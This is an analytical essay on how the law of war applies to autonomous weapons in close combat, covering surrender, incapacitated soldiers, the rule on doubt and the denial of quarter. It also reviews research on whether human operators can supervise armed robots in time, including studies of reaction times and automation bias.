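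The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. An attack drone's video looks the same whether a pilot or a program placed the targeting box around the soldier. To tell which, investigators would need the drone's software settings and flight log. A small drone usually destroys both when it explodes, unless it has already transmitted them.

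## Why is it harder to apply the law of war at close range?

In close combat most targets are people, and the law may protect them because of what they are doing or what has just happened to them. An enemy warship or radar is a military objective by nature, so a judgement made before launch will usually still be correct when the weapon strikes. But a soldier who was a lawful target when a drone took off may be unconscious or have his hands up when it arrives.

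This difference underlies much of the ICRC's case against aiming autonomous weapons at people. The ICRC argues that users should direct these weapons only at targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike, and that people move and behave in too many ways to meet this condition. The legal status of objects can also change. A warship's crew can surrender, and houses and lorries in close combat are military objectives only while troops use them. But a ship surrenders as a unit, whereas ten soldiers in a trench may each surrender, pass out or keep fighting within the same minute.

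A weapon would use similar sensors to target people and objects, such as cameras, heat sensors and radar. But the gap between what these sensors can measure and what matters in law is wider for people.

| Rule | What a sensor can measure | What matters in law |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Raised hands, a dropped object, a white cloth, spoken words | Whether the person clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and then neither fights nor flees |
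| Wounds and unconsciousness | Stillness, body heat, posture, visible injuries | Whether the person is incapacitated and therefore unable to defend himself |
| Direct part in hostilities | A rifle and its direction, digging, a phone at someone's ear | Whether the act is part of the hostilities, and whether it is still going on |
| Doubt | How closely a person matches a stored pattern | Whether the circumstances as a whole justify treating the person as a target |
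| Cancelling an attack | Changes since launch | Whether it has become apparent that the attack would be unlawful, and whether anyone can still stop it |
| Denying quarter | At most, how many people are still moving | Whether the force is fighting on the basis that nobody will survive |

### Surrender

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat or who "should be recognized" as such in the circumstances. An attacker can therefore break the rule by failing to notice a surrender. Umbrello and Wood's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* adds that the Protocol makes such an attack a war crime only if the attacker knew the person was hors de combat.

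States have not agreed on a single signal for surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Gestures can also be ambiguous. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands makes some of the same movements as one about to shoulder the rifle and fire, and sensor readings of the two could look similar.

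Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, was the first to examine the problem of recognising surrender in detail. He is a philosopher and a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and writes about ethics rather than law. He accepts that software may learn to find enemy soldiers, for example by detecting a heat source the size of a person within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To recognise surrender, the software must also work out what the person is doing, such as leaving cover or dropping the firearm.

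Sparrow thinks a robot must also identify intentions, because the signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit. On his analysis, a person who surrenders intends to stop fighting, intends others to see this, and intends to make it unreasonable for them to miss it. Enemy troops may also feign surrender. This is a form of perfidy, the abuse of legal protection to gain a military advantage. They could raise their hands whenever a robot approached and pick up their rifles once it had gone. Even a sincere surrender might not last, because most robots cannot take prisoners. Sparrow suggests that soldiers nobody collected would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time.

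Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so it is up to him to make himself understood, and no one else has to guess what he intends. He can lay down his weapon and raise his hands, hoist a white flag, or say that he surrenders. Wood argues that machines can reliably recognise such signals, and cites claims that some South Korean sentry guns already do. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, agree that autonomous weapons will eventually be well able to do this, if they can't already.

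Wood is right about the legal test, and Sparrow's third intention comes close to it, because a signal that others could not reasonably miss is a clear one. Perfidy is also less of a legal obstacle than Sparrow implies. A robot that holds fire at every sign of surrender complies with Article 41. If the enemy exploits this by faking surrender, the harm to the robot's side is military rather than legal, though it may include the deaths of soldiers following the robot.

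But Wood's argument doesn't show that machines can recognise surrender in close combat. A man in a collapsed dugout who can move only one arm might wave a pale sock through a gap at night. Another soldier would probably understand him, but software trained to look for two raised hands might not. A sentry gun on a fixed mount always watches the same ground, which is much easier than searching a smoky building from a moving drone.

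Sparrow considers several ways around the problem. A robot could ask a person for permission before every attack, but then it would not be autonomous and could not attack without a working communications link. Units could carry electronic surrender beacons. Or a robot could attack only people who are firing, since they have clearly not surrendered. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when the robot came near, and Sparrow concedes that a weapon with this effect would still be useful.

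He also does not claim that a weapon that cannot recognise surrender is always unethical. If it strikes soon after launch, the person launching it may be able to judge whether the target has surrendered. This is much less plausible for a weapon that circles for a long time and then picks its own target.

### The Russian soldiers who surrendered to robots

In summer 2025, two Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region surrendered to NC13's ground robots and drones, which a pilot controlled from miles behind the front. An April 2026 CNN report by Kottasová and colleagues describes the men with their hands in the air, carefully following orders. The episode shows how surrender can work without a human captor nearby.

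NC13's commander, Zinkevych, claimed a first that CNN's reporters call hard to corroborate. He also said that the position fell "without a single shot being fired". According to another account, a drone dropped a bomb and a vehicle full of explosives blew up. If that account is right, his statement can be true only in a narrow sense.

If the account is broadly right, it is good evidence that soldiers can make their intention to surrender clear to people watching remotely through cameras. It also counts against a view Sparrow mentions, that soldiers can surrender only to a unit able to take control of them. The pilot was in no danger, so could wait and see what the two men did.

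People interpreted the raised hands and decided to accept the surrender, so the case is not evidence that an autonomous weapon could have done the same. If software had directed the vehicles at any human-shaped source of heat, the gesture might have made no difference. The case also does not show how often such surrenders succeed, because a unit has good reason to publicise a success and little reason to publicise an attempt in which the men were killed.

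### Wounds and unconsciousness

Article 41 protects someone who is unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness, and "therefore" incapable of defending himself. A wound alone is not enough, so a badly wounded soldier who keeps shooting is still a lawful target.

A heat camera can show a warm body lying still in a trench. The soldier may be unconscious, asleep, hiding or taking aim, or may have died a few minutes ago. The law protects an unconscious soldier but not a sleeping one, and the two may look identical on camera. Movement can also mislead. The ICRC notes that wounded soldiers may gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to surrender and get medical care, which could look like an advance.

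Wood replies that the law takes account of what an attacker can know. Under the Rendulic Rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, a court judges commanders and soldiers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before firing. The pilot of a fast aircraft strafing the same trench has almost no way of knowing whom the first pass wounded. That limitation doesn't make air attacks unlawful, so Wood argues that an autonomous weapon isn't unlawful merely because it cannot recognise wounds.

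This is a good answer to the claim that every weapon must be able to detect an unconscious soldier. It is less helpful for close combat, where an autonomous weapon would often take over the infantryman's job rather than the pilot's. If a drone hovers three metres from a man and its camera shows that he is bleeding and unarmed, it has much the same information as a soldier standing there would.

Wood writes that a system's limitations are no excuse, and that they determine where a force may use it. Otherwise, a commander could perhaps lower the standard by sending a drone with a worse camera, since less information would then be available. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British campaign group Article 36, states that the duty to verify includes checking that targets are not protected. On that reading, it would be hard to defend sending a weapon that cannot detect wounds into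 a trench that a soldier or a remote operator could have looked into first. The comparison with a pilot works better for a munition that dives at a defended position from a kilometre away.

### Soldiers who cannot harm their attacker

Article 41 also protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party", which most obviously means prisoners. Umbrello and Wood argue that it covers many more people. They imagine a Coalition tank brigade in the 1991 Gulf War that meets an Iraqi platoon in the desert. The Iraqis have rifles, which are useless against tanks, and no visible means of calling for help. They have not surrendered, but Umbrello and Wood consider them out of the fight. The tank crews may drive on, disarm them or capture them, but may not simply open fire. If the Iraqis refuse an order to throw down their rifles, they lose their protection.

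If Coalition infantry are walking beside the tanks, however, the tank crews may attack the Iraqis, because the Iraqis can now kill someone, even though they are no better able to defend themselves.

Umbrello and Wood apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. Armed fighters in the hills cannot hurt a drone flying overhead on another mission, but they can hurt the commandos it might be protecting on the ground. A sensor can detect the fighters' rifles in both cases, but to apply this reading of the rule, the weapon would also need information on which friendly troops or civilians the fighters could reach. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single setting would suit every weapon and battle, and that commanders must be able to change the settings as the situation changes, for instance when a city district changes hands.

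This is a weak account of the present law. Armies routinely bomb soldiers who cannot hit back. A troop train far from the front is a lawful target even if nobody aboard can defend it, and Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct answer to this example. Wood has since called a broad reading of the phrase "arguably incorrect", because people who are neither captive nor incapacitated can still choose to fight, and even an unarmed person can kill.

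Their practical conclusion is more convincing than their reading of the law. A commander who learns that a garrison has agreed to lay down its arms at noon must be able to pass this on to every weapon in the area.

Trabucco and Heller object that recognising surrender requires only knowing which actions count as surrender, not sensitivity to context. This objection largely does not address Umbrello and Wood's argument, since they say they are mainly concerned with power and incapacity, not surrender.

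### Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities

In a war between two regular armies, uniforms largely show who is a fighter, and Wood thinks machines can already recognise them. In a war against an armed group, fighters may dress like everyone else, and civilians may carry rifles because the area is dangerous. Members of the group with a continuous combat role are lawful targets even when they are not fighting. Other civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

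The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell them for profit, but if he is stealing them to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in hostilities. The theft would look the same on camera in either case.

Wood acknowledges that acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by phone, carrying supplies to fighters and planting bombs can all count as direct participation in hostilities, and are hard to detect. He proposes programming the weapon to treat everyone as a civilian until it has conclusive evidence otherwise, such as a person aiming a weapon at friendly troops or at people whom the law protects. Trabucco and Heller endorse a similar limit, under which a weapon could attack by itself only those who are unquestionably lawful targets.

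This proposal answers the ICRC's example well, because the weapon would ignore the thief whatever his motive. Careful soldiers already follow a similar practice. A machine can also wait longer than a soldier because it has no life to lose. The proposal still depends on the software correctly judging whether the object is a gun and whether its owner is threatening someone. A farmer who turns round with a rifle on his shoulder, for example, may briefly point it at a patrol without meaning to. The machine would also have to stop attacking once a civilian is no longer taking part in the fighting, because he then regains protection.

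These settings have considerable military disadvantages. A weapon that used them would ignore the lookout and the man planting the bomb, who may be the greatest danger to a patrol. Waiting until an enemy takes aim would also endanger any soldiers walking beside the weapon.

### The rule on doubt

Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. The ICRC explains that attackers in doubt must also consider the particular situation and decide whether there are enough indications to justify an attack. Recognition software scores how closely a person matches what it has learned about fighters. A high score can still leave a great deal of doubt, because the chance of a mistake also depends on who else is nearby.

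Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of fighters and 5 percent of everyone else. The assumption has some basis. Trabucco and Heller mention PatScan, a doorway security system that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95 percent accuracy, although finding a weapon is easier than establishing that its owner is a fighter. The table gives the average results for three groups of people.

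| People in view | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fighters and 45 civilians | 4.75 | 2.25 | 32% |
| 9 fighters and 1 civilian | 8.55 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 5 fighters, 4 soldiers hors de combat and 1 civilian | 4.75 | 3.85 | 45% |

In the first group, which might be a market, about a third of the flags are wrong, because the detector flags 5 percent of the 45 civilians, or about two people, and there are only five fighters to flag. In the second, which might be a trench, under 1 percent of the flags are wrong. To match that error rate in the first group, the detector would have to flag only about 0.06 percent of civilians, roughly one-eightieth of the current share.

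The third group is the same nine soldiers in the trench a few minutes later, after four of them have surrendered or passed out. If the detector relies on uniforms and body outlines, it will flag these four as often as the others. Nearly half of its flags will be wrong, even though the detector and the people in view are the same. A test that used only healthy fighters and civilians would not have revealed this problem.

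A person whom the detector flags in the market has a 68 percent chance of being a fighter. That would satisfy Norway's more-likely-than-not test, but probably not the reasonable certainty that France and Spain require. Attackers can and should use other information, such as the time of day and what people in the crowd are doing. The example favors the detector, because it assumes that the error rates are the same in a busy market as in a trench.

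The presumption concerns civilian status. If an enemy soldier may be unconscious, Article 41 applies instead, and its test is whether the attacker should have recognised his condition.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

An attacker must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful, for instance because the target has surrendered. At close range there is very little time to notice this. Suppose an attack drone is approaching a soldier at 20 metres per second, and he drops his rifle when the drone is 30 metres away. The drone will reach him in a second and a half. If its software needs one second of video to distinguish surrender from an attempt to take aim, the drone has half a second, or ten metres, to turn away.

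A soldier has even less opportunity to recall a rifle bullet, and nobody expects him to, because the duty to call off an attack extends only to what is feasible. But he usually watches the target until he pulls the trigger, and the bullet arrives a fraction of a second later. The user of an autonomous weapon may have made the last human judgement half an hour before the weapon strikes.

If no person is watching, it is also unclear to whom anything could "become apparent". The ICRC wants designs that let a user monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. It says that technical features such as automatic deactivation are not enough on their own to meet the duty to take all feasible precautions. It also says that the law may require an attacker with two autonomous weapons to choose the one that lets a user intervene more quickly.

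If a machine may carry out part of the legal assessment, as the more permissive view holds, software could fulfil some of this duty by breaking off the attack itself. Automatic cancellation might be the best chance of survival for a soldier who raises his hands two seconds before impact, provided the software recognises the gesture. A drone could have both an operator who can stop it and software that turns it away.

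### The ban on denying quarter

A force denies quarter if it orders that there shall be no survivors, threatens the enemy with this, or fights on that basis. The ban on denying quarter covers the conduct of a whole operation, so it could apply even if each strike were hard to criticise.

The ICRC argues that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness may violate the ban in some circumstances, particularly when a force uses many of them at once. Suppose a commander sends 20 drones against a trench held by ten soldiers, and each drone dives at any warm human shape it finds. The first six drones kill three soldiers and badly wound three. The other 14 will then attack anyone still warm, including the wounded and anyone who has thrown down his rifle. The commander never ordered that nobody should survive, but the drones' settings make that result very likely.

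Wood accepts much of this in a footnote, where he writes that an autonomous weapon that guaranteed the deaths of all enemy combatants would be unlawful. Autonomous weapons will therefore arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are hors de combat, unless forces use them in a way that avoids the problem, such as a single strike after which the weapon cannot attack the wounded. Wood and the ICRC would presumably both object to the 20 drones, but the ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits anti-personnel autonomous weapons altogether, while Wood would judge each use separately.

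### The comparison with a bomb

Wood also argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than weapons everyone accepts. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, so the people who drop it have to make that distinction.

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilian workers inside and an office building next door. An attacker can either drop a precision-guided bomb or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun. The bomb would kill everyone in the command centre. The drone recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, and Wood expects it to kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians. He assumes that the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths, so either weapon would satisfy proportionality. He concludes that the law requires the attacker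 to use the drone because it would kill fewer civilians, unless there are overriding military reasons not to.

One objection is that the bomb would kill the cleaners incidentally, whereas the drone would single them out and shoot them. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. The person who launches it is attacking the command centre, just like the person who drops the bomb.

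If the alternative is the bomb, Wood has a strong humanitarian case, since at least some of the civilians would survive. His legal case is weaker because it depends on treating the whole raid as one attack on a building. In the ICRC's view, each person an autonomous weapon selects is the target of a separate attack, and a cleaner with a mop is not a lawful target.

The example also conflicts with Wood's own footnote on denying quarter. The drone is supposed to kill every soldier in the building. If it goes from room to room and recognises only uniforms and weapons, it will also shoot soldiers who have surrendered. A bomb may kill just as many people, but it does so in one strike, so no one has time to surrender during the attack.

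In close combat, commanders often have alternatives to an autonomous drone besides a bomb. A squad could clear the building, or an operator could fly the same drone by remote control and check whether a person is holding a weapon or a mop before shooting. An autonomous attack expected to kill three to five civilians would be much harder to justify when compared with these options than with a bomb, unless the squad would probably kill as many.

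### The comparison with frightened soldiers

Soldiers make many of the same mistakes as machines. Trabucco and Heller, then both at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, complain that critics examine the limits of machines but take the reliability of soldiers for granted. They cite research in which noise, heat, lack of sleep, time pressure and fear impaired people's performance. Soldiers also tend to identify unknown vehicles as hostile because they expect to meet the enemy. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too.

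In one reported case from Afghanistan, American soldiers saw a group of women and girls cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where insurgents had attacked Americans before. None of the group was wearing a headscarf, because they were using the scarves to carry the grass, so the soldiers mistook them for men. They also mistook the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all between 6 and 17 years old.

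Citing a 2018 study by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, Trabucco and Heller also report that misidentification by people caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war. As worded, the claim seems too broad, since insurgents' bombs killed many civilians whom nobody had misidentified. They report that friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War accounted for 24 percent of American casualties and 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles destroyed. These figures show that identification often fails in battle, but not how often soldiers shoot people who are surrendering.

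How much this argument achieves depends on the standard that a machine has to meet. Sparrow describes three possibilities:

- as good as soldiers actually are
- as good as a soldier who makes every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered
- close to perfect

He does not choose between the three standards. Trabucco and Heller's evidence is strongest under the first, because it shows how far real soldiers fall short. Under the second, a tired soldier's negligence would not excuse the same mistake by a machine. The argument for the third is that a machine might not share human limits, and that soldiers who have surrendered have a right to complete protection.

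Trabucco and Heller say that nobody has systematically compared people and machines, and they do not claim to have shown that machines already do better. They propose dividing each legal rule into separate tasks and comparing people and machines on each one. They are right that software does not panic or get tired, but it can make errors that resemble human ones. Wood's imaginary drone mistakes a mop for a rifle, an error similar to the one the soldiers in Afghanistan made with the sickles. A detector trained mostly on footage of battles may classify too many villagers as fighters, much as a nervous patrol does. If thousands of drones run the same software, they may all make the same mistake.

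A fair comparison should also include remote operators. Much of the advantage that Trabucco and Heller attribute to autonomy comes from taking the soldier out of danger, and remote operation does this too. The pilot who accepted the two Russians' surrender had no reason to fear being shot. Remote operators can still be tired, biased or overworked, and they depend on a radio link. If the video cuts out as a soldier raises his hands, the operator cannot know that he has surrendered.

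## Can people supervise autonomous systems during close combat?

People can supervise an autonomous weapon in close combat if they have time to foresee a mistake and prevent it, but at short range they often lack that time. An operator may have 20 seconds to call off a drone that begins its attack from 400 metres away, but no time to prevent the first shot from a gun already pointed at someone. Supervision here means watching a weapon that can attack by itself and being able to stop it, rather than aiming and firing it by remote control.

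### The time needed to stop a weapon

Suppose an armed ground vehicle guards a street in automatic mode while a sergeant watches its video from a cellar. A man steps out of a doorway carrying a length of pipe, and the vehicle's software classifies it as a rifle. To save him, five things have to happen:

1. The sergeant notices the man and sees the gun turning towards him.
2. She understands that he is holding a pipe.
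3. She decides to intervene.
4. She presses a button, and the command travels to the vehicle.
5. The gun stops.

The first three steps are hard to time separately. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) tested combat identification aids for infantry at a Canadian defence laboratory. They did not use response times, because their subjects did not indicate when they first noticed a target.

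Other studies have timed noticing, deciding and reacting together. In *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair and colleagues, 2011), police officers who were already aiming at an armed volunteer took an average of 0.39 seconds to fire once he started to shoot. Zhang and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies of automated driving and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the car. The table uses the police figure for a sergeant who is watching the right spot, and the drivers' figure for one who is busy with something else. The times for the link and the gun are assumptions.

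| Step | Alert sergeant | Distracted sergeant |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the screen | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Sergeant notices, understands, decides and presses | 0.4 s | 2.7 s |
| Command reaches the vehicle | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Gun stops | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Total | 0.9 s | 3.2 s |

How much this delay matters depends on the weapon. The examples below use the drone speed and the machine gun's rate of fire from earlier sections.

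| Situation | Time available | Alert operator | Distracted operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun that already points at the target | None | 7 to 9 rounds fired before it stops | 24 to 32 rounds fired before it stops |
| Attack drone 30 metres from the target | 1.5 s | 0.6 s left for the drone to turn away | Too late |
| Attack drone 400 metres from the target | 20 s | Enough time | Enough time |

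Both experiments probably make the sergeant's task look easier than it would be. The police officers were watching one person and knew what he might do. The car usually warned the drivers, but software that has mistaken a pipe for a rifle will not warn anyone of its mistake. Recognising a pipe on a small screen is also harder than seeing someone raise a gun.

Designers can give supervisors more time by making the weapon announce its target and wait, say, five seconds before it fires. This delay, like waiting for an enemy to take aim, suits a vehicle guarding an empty street better than one with soldiers beside it, because an enemy could shoot them during the wait. In the police experiment, the volunteer with the gun took only 0.38 seconds to shoot.

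### Lost links, late data and narrow views

The sergeant cannot stop the gun without a working link, so designers must choose what the gun does when the link fails. If it keeps operating, nobody is supervising it. If it can fire only while it receives a continuous permission signal, it stops when the link is lost. The second design is safer for the man with the pipe, but it lets an enemy disable the gun with a jammer.

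Late information can cause harm even when the link works. Bryant and Smith gave 24 people a simulated handheld map with blue dots that marked friendly soldiers. In two of four rounds, the dots lagged ten seconds behind the soldiers' movements. The subjects hit about as many enemies as before but shot significantly more friendly soldiers, and telling them about the delay did not solve the problem.

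A soldier can walk about 15 metres in ten seconds, so a map that is ten seconds old could show nobody where a friendly soldier now stands. Bryant and Smith wrote in 2011 that real tracking systems typically lagged by several minutes. Newer systems may be faster, but a supervisor who relies on such a map to decide whether to stop a weapon could face the same problem.

A drone's camera can also miss what the supervisor most needs to see. A camera with a 40-degree field of view shows an area about 36 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres, but only about 7 metres wide at 10 metres. As the drone closes in, the supervisor sees the target more clearly but loses sight of a family ten metres to its left. A second drone watching from above can help, but someone then has to compare two pictures in the same few seconds.

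### Fear, fatigue and junior rank

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian research project on how soldiers tell friend from enemy. The project's model treats the decision as a running total. A rifle or an unfamiliar uniform raises the soldier's readiness to identify someone as hostile, a familiar badge lowers it, and the soldier acts once it passes a threshold. Fear, fatigue, training and orders can change the starting level or the threshold, so two soldiers may reach different decisions from the same evidence.

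To test the model, the researchers had 28 Canadian reservists patrol a simulated village in four sets of 12 encounters. In the sets where they were warned to expect a general threat, the reservists reported more hostile people. They were not significantly better at identifying real enemies, and they mistook friends or neutral people for enemies slightly more often. A supervisor who expects an attack may similarly be less likely to question a weapon that has just found a target. But a warning on a computer screen is a very weak substitute for fear, so the experiment cannot show how large the effect would be under fire.

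A remote supervisor in a shelter may be calmer, but may also know the soldiers whose lives depend on the gun.

The supervisor's rank matters because a corporal may have to do alone what analysts, lawyers and senior officers do together before a planned strike. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Saxon (2016) discusses the "long screwdriver", which is senior commanders' use of modern communications to control distant attacks. He observes that faster autonomous weapons reduce this control. If there is no time to call headquarters, the person watching the screen has to decide.

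Saxon also argues that commanders cannot direct a weapon at a specific military objective, as the law requires, unless they properly understand how it works. A corporal who receives a vehicle with a preinstalled target profile may know how to switch it on without knowing which objects it tends to mistake for a rifle. She may also hesitate to stop a gun that her platoon commander has ordered into action. Her unit can reduce that hesitation by giving her standing authority to stop the weapon, but the unit cannot give her more time or a better picture.

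### How many robots can one person supervise?

The standard estimate of how many robots one person can handle is called fan-out in research on human-robot interaction. Olsen and Goodrich set out the idea in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Fan-out usually depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it.

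Number of robots = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each robot can be left alone for 20 seconds (its neglect time) and each intervention takes 10 seconds, one operator can manage three robots, because the operator has time to deal with two others while one works alone. If contact with the enemy cuts the neglect time to 2 seconds, the number falls to 1.2, or about one robot. An operator who could manage three robots before contact can therefore have too many as soon as fighting starts.

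The estimate is an average and assumes that the robots need help at different times. An ambush may affect all of them at once. If three robots need attention together, the operator reaches the second after 10 seconds and the third after 20, even though neither can be left for more than 2 seconds. The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to work out what has changed since last looking at a robot. If that takes 5 seconds, each intervention lasts 15 seconds and the estimate falls from three robots to about 2.3.

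Shorter interventions raise the number again. If the operator spends one second on each robot, the formula gives three robots even with a neglect time of two seconds. One second may be enough to press a button but not to examine a target. A claim that one soldier can control ten armed robots therefore means little without a description of what the soldier does for each one.

Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable work. For a supply vehicle, it might end when the vehicle leaves the track, and one person may well be able to watch several. For an armed vehicle that can fire by itself, it should end before the vehicle might attack the wrong person, which on a busy street could be at any moment.

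### Do soldiers rely too much on automated aids?

Even a supervisor with plenty of time may accept a machine's mistake. Researchers have studied this mainly with aids that help people identify targets.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) reports one of the more realistic experiments. Twelve American military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. The targets stayed up for three to four seconds or until they were hit. In each run, ten targets wore an enemy camouflage pattern and five wore a friendly one. The soldiers could press a switch on the rifle to hear either "friend" or "unknown" through a headset.

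The soldiers fired without an aid, with an aid that recognised all five friends, and with an aid that recognised only three of them. They also wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light. Over 108 runs and 1,620 target appearances, the number of friends they shot depended on both the reliability of the aid and the darkness of the goggles. Neither significantly affected the number of enemies they missed.

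Kogler had expected the extra check to slow the soldiers down, but found no practical increase in reaction time. This suggests that a check can fit into a few seconds, at least when it is as simple as this one, which had two possible answers and a switch already under the soldier's hand.

The example also shows why an aid's reliability should affect how people use it. With the perfect aid, all ten "unknown" targets were enemies. With the weaker aid, 12 targets came back as "unknown", and two of them, or 17 percent, were friends. A soldier who considers shooting a friend ten times as bad as letting an enemy escape should shoot only if the chance that the target is an enemy is above about 91 percent. An "unknown" from the perfect aid meets that threshold, but with the weaker aid the chance is only 83 percent, so he needs another look.

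People do not always make this adjustment. Kogler describes an earlier laboratory study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in which students used an aid that was 60, 75 or 100 percent reliable to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. The students relied on the aid too heavily more often than too little, and were not especially sensitive to how reliable it was.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands examined one remedy, telling people how reliable the aid is, in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), which was part of the project that Bryant summarises. They compared how readily people fired with how readily they should have fired, given the aid's reliability and the seriousness of each kind of error. People had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves, but relied on the aid more appropriately when the researchers told them. In a later experiment in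 the same project, people distinguished targets better when a symbol on the display faded as the aid's reliability fell.

Those results seem to conflict with Bryant and Smith's finding that a warning about delayed data did not help, perhaps because people had to use the information differently. Someone who knows that an aid misses two friends in five can be more careful with every "unknown", but someone who knows that a map is ten seconds old has to imagine where each friend has gone since then. Telling operators about a weakness is likely to help most when they can act on it without much extra thought. In battle, reliability may also change with smoke, damage or a new enemy uniform, and perhaps nobody will know the current figure.

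Aids can still improve performance. In Bryant and Smith's first experiment, another 24 people used either the map without a delay, a light on the rifle that turned blue when they aimed at a friend, or no aid. They hit more enemies and shot fewer friends with either aid than without one, and neither aid was clearly better. They were readier to shoot with the map and tended to hold back with the light or no aid.

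*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of misplaced trust. In two experiments with 558 people in total, participants briefly saw aerial images with symbols that marked enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images without its symbol, decided whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, though they did not know this, and they could change their answers. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

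Making people decide before they see a machine's advice does not always protect their judgement. Many of Holbrook's participants decided first and still changed their minds. However, they relied on only a faint memory of the image, and a soldier looking at a clear live picture might resist bad advice more often.

Trust also varies with how much people know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introduction to a new system could lead them to trust it too much. But the subjects were members of the public, and the study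 did not test the effect of such an introduction.

### How closely do these experiments resemble combat?

None of these experiments put a person in charge of an armed robot that could fire by itself. Their subjects decided whether to shoot, with or without advice, whereas a supervisor has to interrupt an attack already under way. The findings on trust probably apply to supervisors to some extent, since both tasks require someone to notice that a machine is wrong, but the experiments did not directly measure how often supervisors would succeed.

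Kogler's test came closest to combat in some respects, with trained soldiers, real rifles and a time limit. But the targets could not shoot back, surrender or use a child as a shield, and their camouflage always showed which side they were on. Bryant and Smith's subjects were laboratory staff, students and other volunteers, who used a mouse to shoot computer figures. The figures appeared one at a time, in software based on the game *Unreal Tournament 2004*.

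Instructions also affected how people behaved. Subjects in Bryant and Smith's pilot studies were so worried about shooting friendly forces that they became overly cautious. The researchers therefore told later subjects that enemy fighters were on their way to attack an orphanage. A different story might have produced different error rates, so we can learn little about combat from the exact rates. Comparisons within the test, such as the increase in friendly fire when data arrived late, are more likely to hold elsewhere.

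In *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking*, Bryant points out that earlier studies of tracking aids for infantry included friends and enemies but no civilians. Civilians make such an aid less informative because it shows only friends, as blue dots, so someone without a dot could be a civilian or an enemy. A soldier who learned to treat everyone without a dot as an enemy would endanger civilians in a town.

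Researchers on the Canadian project planned to test their ideas in a field exercise but dropped the plan because they could not find one that allowed a proper comparison. At a large exercise in Florida in 2008, they could not directly measure how well people made decisions. Bryant warns against taking it "on faith" that an aid that works as designed will improve human performance, and the same caution applies to a stop button.

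### Does close combat need human decisions at all?

If people are too slow to supervise these weapons, one response is that they don't need to. Saxon states this view most clearly, writing that human involvement "is not necessary" in military decisions that call for "more automatic and instinctive behaviour, such as close-quarters combat".

The statement comes from a thesis that mostly argues for human control. Saxon, a lawyer, holds that handing difficult decisions about values to machines damages human dignity, because reasoning about them is central to being a person. Such decisions include weighing civilian lives against military advantage, but not gathering data or, apparently, firing an instinctive shot at close quarters. A soldier who fires by reflex does not reason about values at that moment, so a machine that fires in his place takes no such reasoning away from him.

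The argument is stronger if machines make fewer mistakes than tired or frightened soldiers, which Saxon also thinks is possible in some situations. If a supervisor cannot intervene in time, their main role may be to take the blame when something goes wrong.

The main weakness is that the quickest decisions may also need the most context. A soldier who enters a room and fires within half a second may know that two of his comrades went in through the back, that a family lives downstairs, and that somebody has just shouted in a language he half understands. He reacts quickly partly because he has done some of the thinking beforehand. According to Bryant's account of target identification, expectations formed before a mission help soldiers find and interpret the right cues quickly, but wrong expectations lead them to wrong identifications.

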